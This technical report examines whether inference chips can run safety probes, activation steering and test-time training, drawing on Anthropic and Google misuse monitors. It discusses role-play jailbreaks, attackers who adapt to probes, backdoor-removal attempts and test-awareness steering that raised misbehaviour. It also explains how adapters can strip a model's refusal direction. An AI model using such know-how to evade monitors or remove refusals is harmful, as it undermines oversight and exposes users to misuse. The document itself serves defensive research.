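*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that uses a low-compute linear probe. The probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer, and a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchanges it flags. Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system needed about one-fortieth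 of the computation of an earlier design in which a language model read everything. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions.

In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, a probe that read every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. A chip that exposed only one layer would still allow a useful probe, but that probe might miss more attacks than one that read every layer.

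In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) tested probes that read one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long texts, some around a million tokens long. The probe they selected missed 3%. It passes each token's activations through a small neural network, uses ten attention heads to average the results over windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. This takes more arithmetic than a linear probe but still very little compared with the model.

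The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor, which had an error of 2.04%. Sending Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores reduced the error below that of either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since added probes to public versions of Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

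Both companies' systems monitor for misuse by users. Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception by the model itself, but neither deployment tests how well those probes work.

### Probes on chips other than GPUs

Google's deployed probes almost certainly take their input from TPUs, though Kramár and colleagues do not say which chips run the probes themselves. A probe reads activations that the serving chip has just computed, and Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) write in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* that every generation of Gemini runs on TPUs. GPUs may also serve some of Gemini, since Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the production fleet as "TPU/GPUs" in their study of Gemini's energy use, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The simplest arrangement would be to run the probes on the TPUs too.

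Anthropic also trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. AWS quotes Anthropic's head of compute as saying that almost a million Trainium2 chips train and serve Claude. To screen all of Claude's traffic, Anthropic's probe has to work with activations from all three kinds of chip.

A probe needs to be tested on each kind of chip that runs the model, because the same model can behave differently on different hardware. InfoQ (2025) quotes Anthropic as having "strict equivalence standards" for its versions of Claude, but also describes two faults that occurred on TPUs in 2025 despite those standards. A misconfiguration corrupted some answers from three models, and a hidden compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

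Google's experience with TPUs shows that a company can design a chip for inference that can still run probes. It is weak evidence about chips with fixed weights, because a TPU is only moderately specialized. Google's newest TPU line has separate chips for training and inference. According to Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the inference chip, TPU 8i, supports PyTorch and JAX, the two main programming frameworks for neural networks, along with the serving programs vLLM and SGLang. A developer can write a probe as a few extra lines in the model's code, and the compiler will schedule it with the rest of the model.

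### Why reading activations can be slow

Serving software gets much of its speed by removing the points where an outside tool could read activations. One method is kernel fusion, which combines several kernels (small programs that run on the chip) into one, so the chip can pass intermediate values between steps without writing them to main memory. Another is the CUDA graph, a recording of a long sequence of GPU operations that the GPU can replay without waiting for the computer's main processor to launch each step.

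The usual way to read activations in PyTorch is with a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. A hook has to run on the main processor partway through the model's computation, which a CUDA graph does not allow. To use a hook, the operator generally has to turn off CUDA graphs for the entire model, so a probe that needs 8,192 operations can slow down the model's other 16 billion operations.

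*ProbeX*, one developer's code repository, reports that with one request at a time, ordinary hooks increased the time per token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. The developer then built a "tap" into the graph. This small operation copies one layer's residual stream to a fixed place in memory on every run. It added approximately 0% to the time per token, and a safety probe worked as well on the copied activations as it had offline. These are one person's measurements, but the repository includes the code and results.

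Yu and colleagues found much the same with DMI-Lib, a more elaborate tool for collecting activations from a running model. DMI-Lib adds operations to the CUDA graph that copy activations into a buffer on the GPU. A separate process then moves the activations to the main computer while the model keeps running. In one test, this slowed decoding by about 5%. Without the buffer, DMI-Lib had to use ordinary callbacks, which slowed decoding by 64%. About 95% of that slowdown came from disrupting the model's computation, and the rest came from moving the data.

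In offline tests on three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, DMI-Lib increased running time by 0.4–6.8% while reading seven points in every layer. PyTorch hooks at the same points increased it by 34–60%. When requests arrived one after another, as in a live service, DMI-Lib's overhead averaged about 6%. In one example, exporting every layer's residual stream from Llama 3.1 8B increased the time per token from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds.

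The transfer does become a bottleneck if an operator collects too much data. With 325 reading points, including the attention patterns, DMI-Lib made prefill six to eight times slower. Collecting data from only some of the requests reduced the slowdown in one such test from 692% to 56%. The buffer also took up two gigabytes of memory in a test on an 80-gigabyte GPU, where the largest possible batch fell only from 124 requests to 116. The same buffer would fill the SRAM of four Groq 3 LPUs. On a chip that relies on SRAM, it would therefore be better to calculate scores immediately than to store activations for later.

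vLLM now has its own feature for exporting activations. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it reuses the path that carries activations to a draft model in speculative decoding. A dummy draft model receives the activations and stores them in the same way as a KV cache. The feature saves activations only for the prompt, so it cannot monitor an answer as the model writes it. Its example version also holds up other work while it writes to disk. In a comparison by the developers of DMI-Lib, ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*, vLLM's feature reduced prefill speed by 20–42% and DMI-Lib reduced it by 2–14%.

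Attention patterns are harder to reach than the residual stream because of fused attention routines such as FlashAttention, which processes attention in small blocks and discards each block's scores after using them. The full pattern therefore never exists in memory. On a GPU, a programmer can change the routine to save the scores. If a chip's attention circuit also discarded them and had no output for them, reading them would be impossible.

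Prefix caching creates a different gap. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the software saves that text's keys and values and does not process it again, so a probe has no new activations to read for those tokens. ProbeX found that the software still recomputed the last token of a cached prompt, so a probe that read only that token was unaffected. Probes that relied on earlier tokens were 94.4% blind in a test where requests shared long openings. Forcing the software to recompute everything made those activations available again but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

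Saving the probe's scores with the cache would probably take far fewer resources. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so its score stays valid as long as its keys and values do. In Llama 3.1 8B, a score would add a few bytes to the 131 kilobytes that the cache holds for each token. The operator would have to score the cached text again after changing the probe, but not for every request.

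None of these obstacles is unique to inference chips, and developers have found ways around most of them on GPUs. Those solutions do not automatically work on other hardware. DMI-Lib, for example, depends on code written for NVIDIA's CUDA system. Ibarra and colleagues describe TorchTPU, new software that runs ordinary PyTorch programs on TPUs, although the fastest routines still need code written specifically for the chip. TorchTPU was in private testing in early September 2026, and Google planned to release it as open source in October. Writing an equivalent of DMI-Lib for TPUs would take effort, but a developer could do it without changing the chips.

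### Quantized models and adapters

Inference chips often store weights at low precision, which slightly changes the activations. A probe trained on the original model might then misclassify them. Duan (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* by training linear probes on two small open-weight models, changing the models in various ways, and testing the same probes again. The study measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

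Quantization did little harm to probe performance. In 840 tests with 8-bit and 4-bit versions, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of them and never dropped below 0.70, which Duan treats as the minimum for a usable probe.

ProbeX also found that standard 8-bit and 4-bit methods left its probes intact, but crude 4-bit rounding lowered a privacy probe's score by 0.23. *Silent Alarm* (2026) examined which layers carry a model's safety signal. In five of six models, at least 90% of those layers stayed the same after 4-bit quantization, but in the sixth they all changed. A chip that exposes only a few layers could therefore expose the wrong ones if its designers chose them using a full-precision version of the model.

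These results do not quite cover the HC1, which stores some weights in only 3 bits. They are also weaker evidence about sparse autoencoders than about simple probes. Duan cites earlier work in which compression damaged an autoencoder's features even though the model predicted text as well as before.

Adapters degrade probes more than quantization does. After Duan added LoRA adapters, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, and about 14% of the probes became unusable. When the adapter was trained on top of a 4-bit model, a drop that large occurred in 54% of tests. This setup is the closest match to a customer's situation on the HC1, where the main weights have low precision and an adapter is the only way to change the model. Probes for personal information degraded most, while those for refusals held up well.

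The information had usually moved, not disappeared. Duan collected activations from the original and altered models on the same unlabelled texts, then fitted a matrix M that converted the new activations back into the old form. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it in a targeted test. For a linear probe, the correction adds no work while the model is running, because the operator can combine it with the probe's weights in advance:

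w · (Mx) = (Mᵀw) · x

The chip then needs only a new set of 4,096 weights for each layer that the probe reads. If the manufacturer built the probe into the circuits along with the model, the first adapter a customer installed might make the probe unreliable, and nobody could update its weights. Probe weights should therefore be in writable memory even on a chip whose other weights are permanent.

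### What a chip needs to provide

To run a basic probe, a chip needs a point where its circuits or software can read the residual stream, a small amount of programmable arithmetic to multiply it by a vector and keep a running score, and a way to send the score out. A designer could include all of this while giving up very little speed or memory. Exporting complete activation vectors for a sample of requests would help research on new probes, but an operator does not need to export them for every token.

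Even if a chip has no point where activations can be read, an operator can still monitor some of what the model does. In NVIDIA's arrangement, where GPUs handle prefill and Groq chips handle decoding, a probe on the GPUs could monitor every prompt. That would be enough for a probe like Google's, which monitors only the input, but not for Anthropic's current system, which also monitors the answer.

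The operator could instead run the finished answer through a copy of the model on a GPU and probe the activations there. The GPU can process the answer's tokens in parallel, as it would a prompt's, which is much faster than generating them. In ideal conditions, one Rubin GPU could keep up with about 14 HC1 chips, each producing 17,000 tokens per second. The activations would differ slightly from those on the original chip, so the operator would have to check that the probe still worked.

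This kind of check comes late, though. An HC1 generates 1,000 tokens in about 59 milliseconds, so the answer could be complete before an outside monitor responds. The operator would have to hold the answer back until the check finished, losing some of the speed customers pay for. A probe on the chip, by contrast, can produce its score along with each token.

The public descriptions from Taalas, NVIDIA, Cerebras and Etched discussed earlier do not document a point where customers can read the residual stream during inference. They differ in how much they reveal about programmable arithmetic:

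- Taalas's HC1 accepts LoRA adapters, and multiplying an activation vector by one row of an adapter's matrix A is the same calculation as a linear probe. The chip must therefore already contain most of the necessary circuits.
- Groq's LPU could compute a probe if the compiler included one in the schedule.
- Cerebras's chip is programmable enough to train models, which requires access to activations. That does not mean customers who rent its inference service can see them.
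- Etched does not say how freely customers can program its chips.

Suppliers could add a probe to the Groq and Cerebras chips, and probably to Etched's, through a software update. On the HC1, that would work only if the circuits already had a path for the probe's score to leave the chip. Otherwise customers would have to wait for a new version.

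## Can a specialized chip steer a model by editing its activations?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. This requires more from a chip than probing does, because the altered vector has to be put back into the residual stream before the next layer uses it, whereas a probe can work on a copy.

### Three ways to steer

Researchers start by finding a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to some behaviour. They usually run the model on two sets of examples, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and average the activations at a chosen layer:

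v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

While the model is generating text, software replaces each activation vector h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative one suppresses it (Xu, Mei and colleagues, *EasySteer*, 2025). Anthropic's persona vectors apply this method to character traits. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these vectors can also be used to monitor a trait, because a model's activations move along the vector as the trait appears.

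This is constant steering: every token gets the same push. Capping intervenes only when an activation leaves its normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic researchers, developed it in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open-weight models play up to 275 characters, such as a ghost or a lawyer, and subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant persona. The result is a direction that measures how assistant-like the model currently is. If v has length 1, the dot product h · v gives the position of h along that direction, and the capping rule is:

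new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Despite its name, this rule sets a minimum for h · v. If the limit τ is 5 and h · v is 3, the rule adds 2v to h, which raises h · v to 5. If h · v is 8, the rule changes nothing.

Conditional steering uses a probe to determine whether to edit the model's activations. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) give an example in *OrigaMI*, a system for running such techniques on a live service. At layer 12, the software compares the activation with a vector that represents a particular kind of request. If the two are similar enough, it adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23.

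### Is steering worth preserving?

The best evidence for capping comes from jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on the three models Lu and colleagues tested. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on the two models they report results for, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, without lowering performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence. This is useful but far from a complete defence, since more than a quarter of the attacks would still succeed. They chose their settings using these same tests, so the results may be a little worse elsewhere.

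Capping a single layer was not enough. The best settings capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, so a chip that let software edit activations in only one layer would probably lose much of the benefit.

Steering is also feasible on very large models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used the resulting features to steer the model's chain of thought in real time. It does not say how large the effects were or how much steering slowed the model.

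Other results are less encouraging. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. A direction built from general questions about the model's intentions did no better than random directions. One built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but a defender would not usually know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers.

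In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another case, two vectors steered the model towards different tasks when used separately, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. Operators therefore need to test the exact strengths and combinations of vectors they plan to use, and a chip should let them change both after manufacture.

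Labs also use steering to audit models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an attempt to suppress Mythos 5's awareness that it was being tested. One steering vector reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased its misbehaviour. Two others had smaller and less consistent effects. For comparison, Anthropic also steered with vectors derived from sentence pairs unrelated to testing. A lab can run audits like this on GPUs even if the chips that serve its customers cannot steer.

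### Has a lab steered a model in production?

Anthropic said it briefly steered a model by editing its activations. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card for Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, which lists steering vectors among the methods for making the model less effective at frontier AI development. The other methods were prompt changes and small trained additions to the model. Anthropic did not say how often it used each method.

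Users would not have known when these measures were active. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and within a day or so Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible. The replacement sends such requests to a weaker model. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the original safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures, though it does not say whether steering was responsible.

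Since then, no major lab appears to have said that it steers a model in production. Steering therefore has a weaker record of production use than probes, which Anthropic and Google have both used on live traffic.

### What each method needs from a chip

A constant push is the easiest to support. If the edit comes at the end of a layer, the sum from earlier becomes:

stream after this layer = stream after the previous layer + attention output + (feed-forward output + αv)

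The term in brackets is the ordinary feed-forward output plus a constant, known as a bias, which many neural networks already have. Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, adds a constant c to the outputs of selected attention heads instead. Multiplying by the next matrix W produces another constant, Wc, because W(x + c) = Wx + Wc. An operator can calculate Wc in advance and store it as a bias.

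Adding a constant steering vector αv takes no extra computation if the model already has a bias in the right place, because the operator can add αv to that bias. Llama 3.1 8B has no such bias, so a chip that copied the model exactly would have no place to store one. A designer could add 8 kilobytes of writable memory for each steered layer and reuse the adders that update the residual stream. Hardwiring αv would save that memory, but nobody could then adjust the steering if it turned out to cause harm.

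Capping and conditional steering also need a dot product and a comparison for every token. The table gives approximate requirements for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Operations per token | What the chip must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4,096 per steered layer | A writable vector and an adder |
| Capping | About 16,000 per steered layer | The same, plus a dot product and a comparison |
| Conditional | About 8,000 for the probe, then 4,096 per steered layer | The same as capping, plus memory to carry the probe's decision to later layers |

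These amounts of computation are tiny. Even capping activations in 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B takes about one operation for every 267,000 in the model's forward pass.

Where the edit is made also matters. *VERS* (2026), which steers a small reasoning model, notes that the serving program vLLM stores the residual stream in two parts and adds them later. A constant push can be added to either part, but capping needs the complete sum, because a dot product with only one part would give the wrong value. When several chips each compute part of a layer's output, they must also combine their results before capping. Only one of them should add a constant push, because if eight chips all added it, the push would be eight times as strong as intended.

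### Different settings for different users

A service that decodes for 208 users at once may need to steer the model for only three of them. The chip then has to track which rows of the batch belong to those three as requests start and finish. Blum and colleagues keep a table with one bit for each request-technique pair. The steering routine reads the table on every run and leaves the other users' activations unchanged. A chip that follows a fixed schedule could get the same result by adding αv for every user, with α set to zero for those who don't need steering.

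The KV cache is a bigger problem because steering one layer changes the keys and values in all later layers. Users with different settings therefore cannot share a full cache, even if their prompts begin with the same text. Blum and colleagues' system does not yet support different techniques for requests that share a cached opening. The operator would need a second copy of the cache, and chips that rely on SRAM have little room for one. Steering only after the shared opening would avoid the second copy but might weaken the effect.

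### How much steering slows a GPU

Ordinary steering code disrupts CUDA graphs, just as hooks for probes do. Blum and colleagues found that steering one layer of Llama 3.1 8B increased the time per token by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two popular research tools. Their own system, which puts the edit inside the graph, increased that time by 1.2%.

IBM's vLLM-Hook gives a similar result. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026) reports that a test on the small model Phi-3-mini took 2.67 seconds without steering and 2.71 seconds with it, an increase of about 1.5%. The same steering took 25 seconds with the Hugging Face library, which researchers often use. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that builds steering into CUDA graphs by default and lets each request override the vector, layers and strength. The paper calls the slowdown small but gives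 no figure.

vLLM-Lens, another plug-in for vLLM, supports both steering and probes. In its developers' benchmark, recording activations from one layer made it about 20% slower than vLLM alone. That benchmark did not time steering, which can be cheaper because the edited activations never have to leave the GPU.

EasySteer was somewhat slower than vLLM-Hook. Xu and colleagues tested it on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found that steering all 28 layers reduced throughput by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. Steering a single layer still reduced throughput by 4.2% for long answers. If arithmetic were the main cause, steering 28 layers would have slowed the model far more than steering one, so most of the slowdown probably came from software.

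### Where a specialized chip could make the edit

A developer can add steering to the model's code on a TPU, a Trainium chip or a Cerebras wafer, the same way they would add a probe. This is probably also possible on Groq's LPU. Etched has not published enough about its chips to tell whether they allow it.

NVIDIA's combined racks offer other options, because their GPUs remain programmable. When the GPUs handle attention and the Groq chips handle the feed-forward blocks, GPU software could edit the activations each time the Groq chips return them. When the GPUs run a large model and the Groq chips only draft tokens for it, the operator can steer the large model as usual. The drafts would match its choices less often, which would slow generation somewhat. If the Groq chips do all the decoding, the GPUs can steer only the prompt. The prompt's altered keys and values would still influence the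 answer, but the GPUs would not edit the new tokens' activations.

Among the hardwired designs, the Immutable Tensor Architecture is convenient to steer because software on its host could add a constant to each attention result, much as Inference-Time Intervention does. In the Hardwired-Neurons LPU, a designer could have the unit that updates the residual stream also add a steering vector, but Liu and colleagues do not mention this. If the chip lacked this feature, the operator would have to wait for a revised version or use GPUs to serve the users for whom it wanted to steer the model.

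In Taalas's planned multi-card systems, software on the server could edit activations as they pass between cards, if Taalas allowed it. For DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, it could do so about once every two layers. The HC1 is a single card, so steering its model would have to go through its LoRA adapters instead.

### Can a LoRA adapter replace steering?

An adapter adds BAx to a matrix's output, and this depends on the input x. In the thinnest possible adapter, A is a single row a and B is a single column. If that column is αv, the adapter adds:

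αv × (a · x)

This pushes in the right direction, but the strength changes from token to token. It equals constant steering only if a · x is 1 for every token. An adapter has no bias term of its own, so the operator has to find something in x that barely changes. If one number in x has an average ten times its standard deviation, the best adapter that uses only that number will typically miss the intended strength by about 10%. A number that averages zero is no use. Combining several numbers can reduce the error, but unusual text might still produce a push that is much too strong or too weak, and Hewitt's results are a reason to take that risk seriously.

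A varying strength can also be useful. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) exama case in which GPT-6 Astra improved a small model's maths by editing its weights. The edit was equivalent to steering along a fixed direction with a strength that depended linearly on the activations, as in the formula above. Training the vector that sets the strength improved the results further.

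Adapters can reproduce one kind of steering exactly, which is removing a direction altogether. For a vector v of length 1, the operator sets B = −v and A = vᵀW. The output becomes:

Wx − v(vᵀWx)

This subtracts whatever W would have written along v. If every matrix that writes to the residual stream has such an adapter, the only component along v that remains comes from the token's starting vector. The same operation can remove a model's refusals. Harabor and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names include "abliterated", a term for models whose refusal direction has been removed. A hardwired chip that accepts any customer's adapter would therefore let customers remove refusals, even though nobody can change the chip's main weights.

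A single linear adapter cannot do capping or conditional steering. Doubling its input x always doubles what the adapter adds, while capping must add nothing above the limit. The operator could run a probe elsewhere and choose an adapter for each request, as some GPU serving systems already do, but that would steer the whole answer instead of individual tokens.

The model's own feed-forward blocks may offer a way around this, because they contain the necessary switches. Each feed-forward block in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. A neuron responds to certain patterns in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector when it is active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call such a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" and find that existing neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods do.

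With thin adapters on all three feed-forward matrices, an operator could overwrite one neuron. Two adapters would replace the patterns it responds to with a probe direction p, and the third would replace the vector it writes with v. For an input x, the neuron would then add:

v × (p · x)² × σ(p · x)

Here σ is the sigmoid function from the linear probe. The steering is conditional because the push nearly disappears when p · x is strongly negative and grows with the square of p · x when it is strongly positive. It would use about 111 kilobytes per layer at 16 bits, less than the KV cache for one token, and the model would lose one of the layer's original neurons. Moving the switching point away from zero would again require a nearly constant number in the input.

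The method works algebraically, but it would still need testing on a real chip. It requires adapters on the feed-forward matrices and an exact copy of the weights those adapters have to cancel. Taalas has not said which matrices its adapters can modify, how precisely the HC1 computes them, or whether different users can have different adapters at the same time.

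## Can a chip built for fixed weights support test-time training?

Unlike steering, test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use, so that the model can learn from the text it is processing. This conflicts with inference chips more directly than probes or steering do, because much of these chips' efficiency depends on the weights staying fixed. How serious the conflict is depends on which weights change and how the chip calculates the change.

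### Layers that learn as they read

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) introduced layers that can take the place of attention. Such a layer has no growing KV cache. It keeps a small network f, whose weights W store what the layer remembers of the text. For each token, the layer computes a key k, a value v and a query q, as attention does, and measures how badly f predicts the value from the key:

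error = ½‖f(k) − v‖²

It then takes a gradient step, a small change to W that reduces the error, and outputs f(q) using the new weights. Researchers call W the fast weights. The model's other weights, called slow weights, stay fixed during inference.

In the simplest version, TTT-Linear, f is a single matrix and the step is:

new W = W − η(Wk − v)kᵀ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The chip has to multiply W by k, subtract v, and multiply a column of numbers by a row. TTT-MLP uses a network with two matrices. To update the first, the chip has to send the error back through the second by multiplying it by that matrix's transpose (the matrix with its rows and columns swapped). In both versions, the gradient used for the update passes only through fast weights, which are in writable memory.

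A hardwired chip could therefore run these layers if the model already had them when the designers laid out the circuits. It would also need enough writable memory for the fast weights, whose size varies widely. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses fast weights equal to about 40% of the model's size, compared with 0.1% to 5% in earlier work. Llama 3.1 8B has no such layers, and nobody can add them to an existing HC1.

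### Frequent updates leave a GPU mostly idle

Zhang and colleagues report that earlier test-time training layers often used less than 5% of a GPU's peak arithmetic speed, because they updated their fast weights every 16 to 64 tokens. The roofline model explains why. If a layer multiplies an h by h matrix by b tokens at once, using 16-bit numbers, its best possible arithmetic intensity is:

operations per byte = b ÷ (1 + 2b/h)

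With h = 4,096 and b = 16, the layer performs about 16 operations per byte. NVIDIA's H100 needs about 290 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so the layer can reach only about 5% of peak speed. Batching does not help the way it does with ordinary weights, because each user's text produces different fast weights.

Zhang and colleagues instead updated the weights once per chunk of 2,048 tokens or more, which raised utilization to as much as 70% on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. But the fast weights cannot carry information between tokens in the same chunk, so the model also needs attention over nearby text.

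Newer methods lose less detail. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) describes a method that still processes large chunks but gives each token its own learning rate and momentum. It can match the training speed of simpler chunk methods. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the gradients for all the tokens at once and then corrects them in parallel. On texts of 4,096 tokens, two rounds of correction matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's approximation and ran 32 times as fast. A complete model with 340 million weights trained 4.9 times as fast.

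ParaTTT's speedup applies to training and prefill. During decoding, ParaTTT updates the fast weights after every token, so a GPU may have to read and rewrite them each time. A chip that keeps everything in SRAM could make these updates more easily. Some earlier methods used custom code to hold fast weights in a GPU's SRAM, but Zhang and colleagues note that doing so is difficult with large networks because the GPU divides its SRAM among many processors. Groq's LPU might handle small, frequent updates better than a GPU does, if its compiler can schedule them.

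### Training the model's own blocks

The other form of test-time training applies ordinary gradient steps to a model's existing weights or to an adapter. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) cites AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each problem, the system generated easier versions and trained on them before answering.

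TTT-E2E treats the text it reads as training data. The model predicts each next token and takes a gradient step on its prediction error about every 1,000 tokens. These steps update only the last quarter of the layers, and only one feed-forward block in each. A second feed-forward block in each of those layers stays fixed to protect what the model learned before release.

On an H100, a TTT-E2E model with 3 billion weights processed a prompt of 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention, and predicted text slightly better. Training was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, though a lab would do that on ordinary training hardware. TTT-E2E found a short passkey in 128,000 tokens of text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the model with full attention. It might also fail to recall an operator's safety instruction from near the start of a long conversation, although the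 test used strings unrelated to the surrounding text.

Utilization again limits how often the weights can change. Tandon and colleagues found that updating the weights more than once every 1,000 tokens significantly reduced hardware utilization and made training less stable. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), which also updates a model's existing feed-forward blocks, got its best results with chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens.

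Private weights take a lot of memory on any chip that serves many people. The feed-forward blocks in the last 8 layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain 1.4 billion weights. If these weights changed for every user, each user's copy would take up 2.8 gigabytes at 16 bits, as much as the KV cache for about 21,500 tokens. A Rubin GPU can decode short texts for 208 users with one shared set of weights, but it has room for fewer than 100 private copies.

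### What one gradient step needs

In TTT-E2E, unlike in TTT-Linear or TTT-MLP, the gradient crosses weights that do not change. The same is true of training an adapter. Consider a matrix W with input x, and let g be the gradient that arrives from the layers above. A training step has three parts:

forward pass: y = Wx

gradient for the layer below: Wᵀg

gradient for the weights: gxᵀ

Each part takes two operations per weight. *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines, uses this breakdown to show that training an adapter takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full training. An adapter replaces the third part with a much smaller calculation, but the second part remains because adapters in lower layers need a gradient that has passed back through every frozen matrix above them.

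| Task, for a model with N weights | Operations per token | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 2N | 16 billion |
| Training an adapter | Slightly over 4N | 32 billion |
| Training all the weights | 6N | 48 billion |

The transpose Wᵀ is the hardest requirement for a hardwired chip to meet. A GPU stores W once and can read it in either order, but the Hardwired-Neurons LPU is wired in only one direction, so it cannot compute Wᵀg. A designer could wire in a transposed copy of every matrix, but the weights would then take up about twice the area. Taalas has not said whether the HC1's circuits work in both directions.

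An adapter on the last feed-forward matrix would avoid most of the problem, because its gradient has to pass through only the final matrix that scores the vocabulary. In Llama 3.1 8B, that matrix takes up about a gigabyte, so a host computer could keep a copy and calculate the gradient, as long as the chip exported the necessary activations. This might be enough for a narrow correction. But for long-text memory, Tandon and colleagues found that updating only the last layer or the last 3 layers of a 24-layer model was inadequate, while updating the last 6 worked.

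The backward pass for Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 4.5 megabytes of stored activations per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a 1,000-token chunk. Storing only the residual stream at the start of each layer cuts the total to 262 megabytes, but the chip then has to repeat most of the forward pass to recover the rest. Even the smaller amount would fill half the SRAM of a Groq 3 LPU.

Training an adapter with 42 million weights would also need 670 megabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per weight, which is more than the LPU's entire SRAM. Using the finished adapter takes only 84 megabytes.

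Finally, the chip needs enough precision to record small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008. Adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 therefore leaves it at 1, even after a thousand such steps. Thinking Machines notes that training often uses 32 bits for weights and running averages, while inference uses 16 or fewer. A chip that supports only 4-bit and 8-bit numbers could run a finished adapter but would struggle to train one.

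### Training the adapter on a GPU

The simplest workaround is to train the adapter on a GPU and load it onto the inference chip. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines found that training an adapter worked as well as training all the weights on small and medium-sized datasets. For reinforcement learning on maths problems, an adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, was enough. Adapters fell behind when the dataset exceeded their capacity, and those attached only to attention matrices did worse than those on the feed-forward blocks. A model would therefore be harder to correct on a chip that accepts adapters only on the attention matrices.

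This process could be fast. Training an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million tokens takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A Rubin GPU running at 40% of its peak speed would finish in around 200 seconds, and a PCI Express 5.0 slot could transfer the result in about a millisecond. Testing the new adapter would take much longer than training it.

A GPU could even update the adapter during a conversation. Under ideal conditions, it would need 8 milliseconds to train on 1,000 tokens, while an HC1 takes 59 milliseconds to generate them, so one Rubin GPU could keep up with about seven HC1s. The company would also have to buy that GPU, and each chip's adapter would always be slightly behind its output. The GPU would also need the exact rounded weights on the chip, or it would train the adapter for a slightly different model.

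Several chip designs divide the work this way. *ROMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip for phones, robots and other devices. It stores the main model in 1.86 gigabytes of read-only memory and the adapters in SRAM. In the paper's evaluation, widening the adapter from 16 to 64 numbers increased prefill time by less than 5%. *TOM* (2026) describes a similar design and suggests shrinking adapters further by restricting their weights to three values.

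Adapters must share the chip's memory with the KV cache. Wang and colleagues say the 288 megabytes of SRAM on their chip can hold an adapter 64 numbers wide along with the cache for about 4,000 tokens. But at the 16-bit precision they use for the cache, a Llama model with 8 billion weights needs 537 megabytes to cache that many tokens. The cache would have to be compressed or the texts kept shorter.

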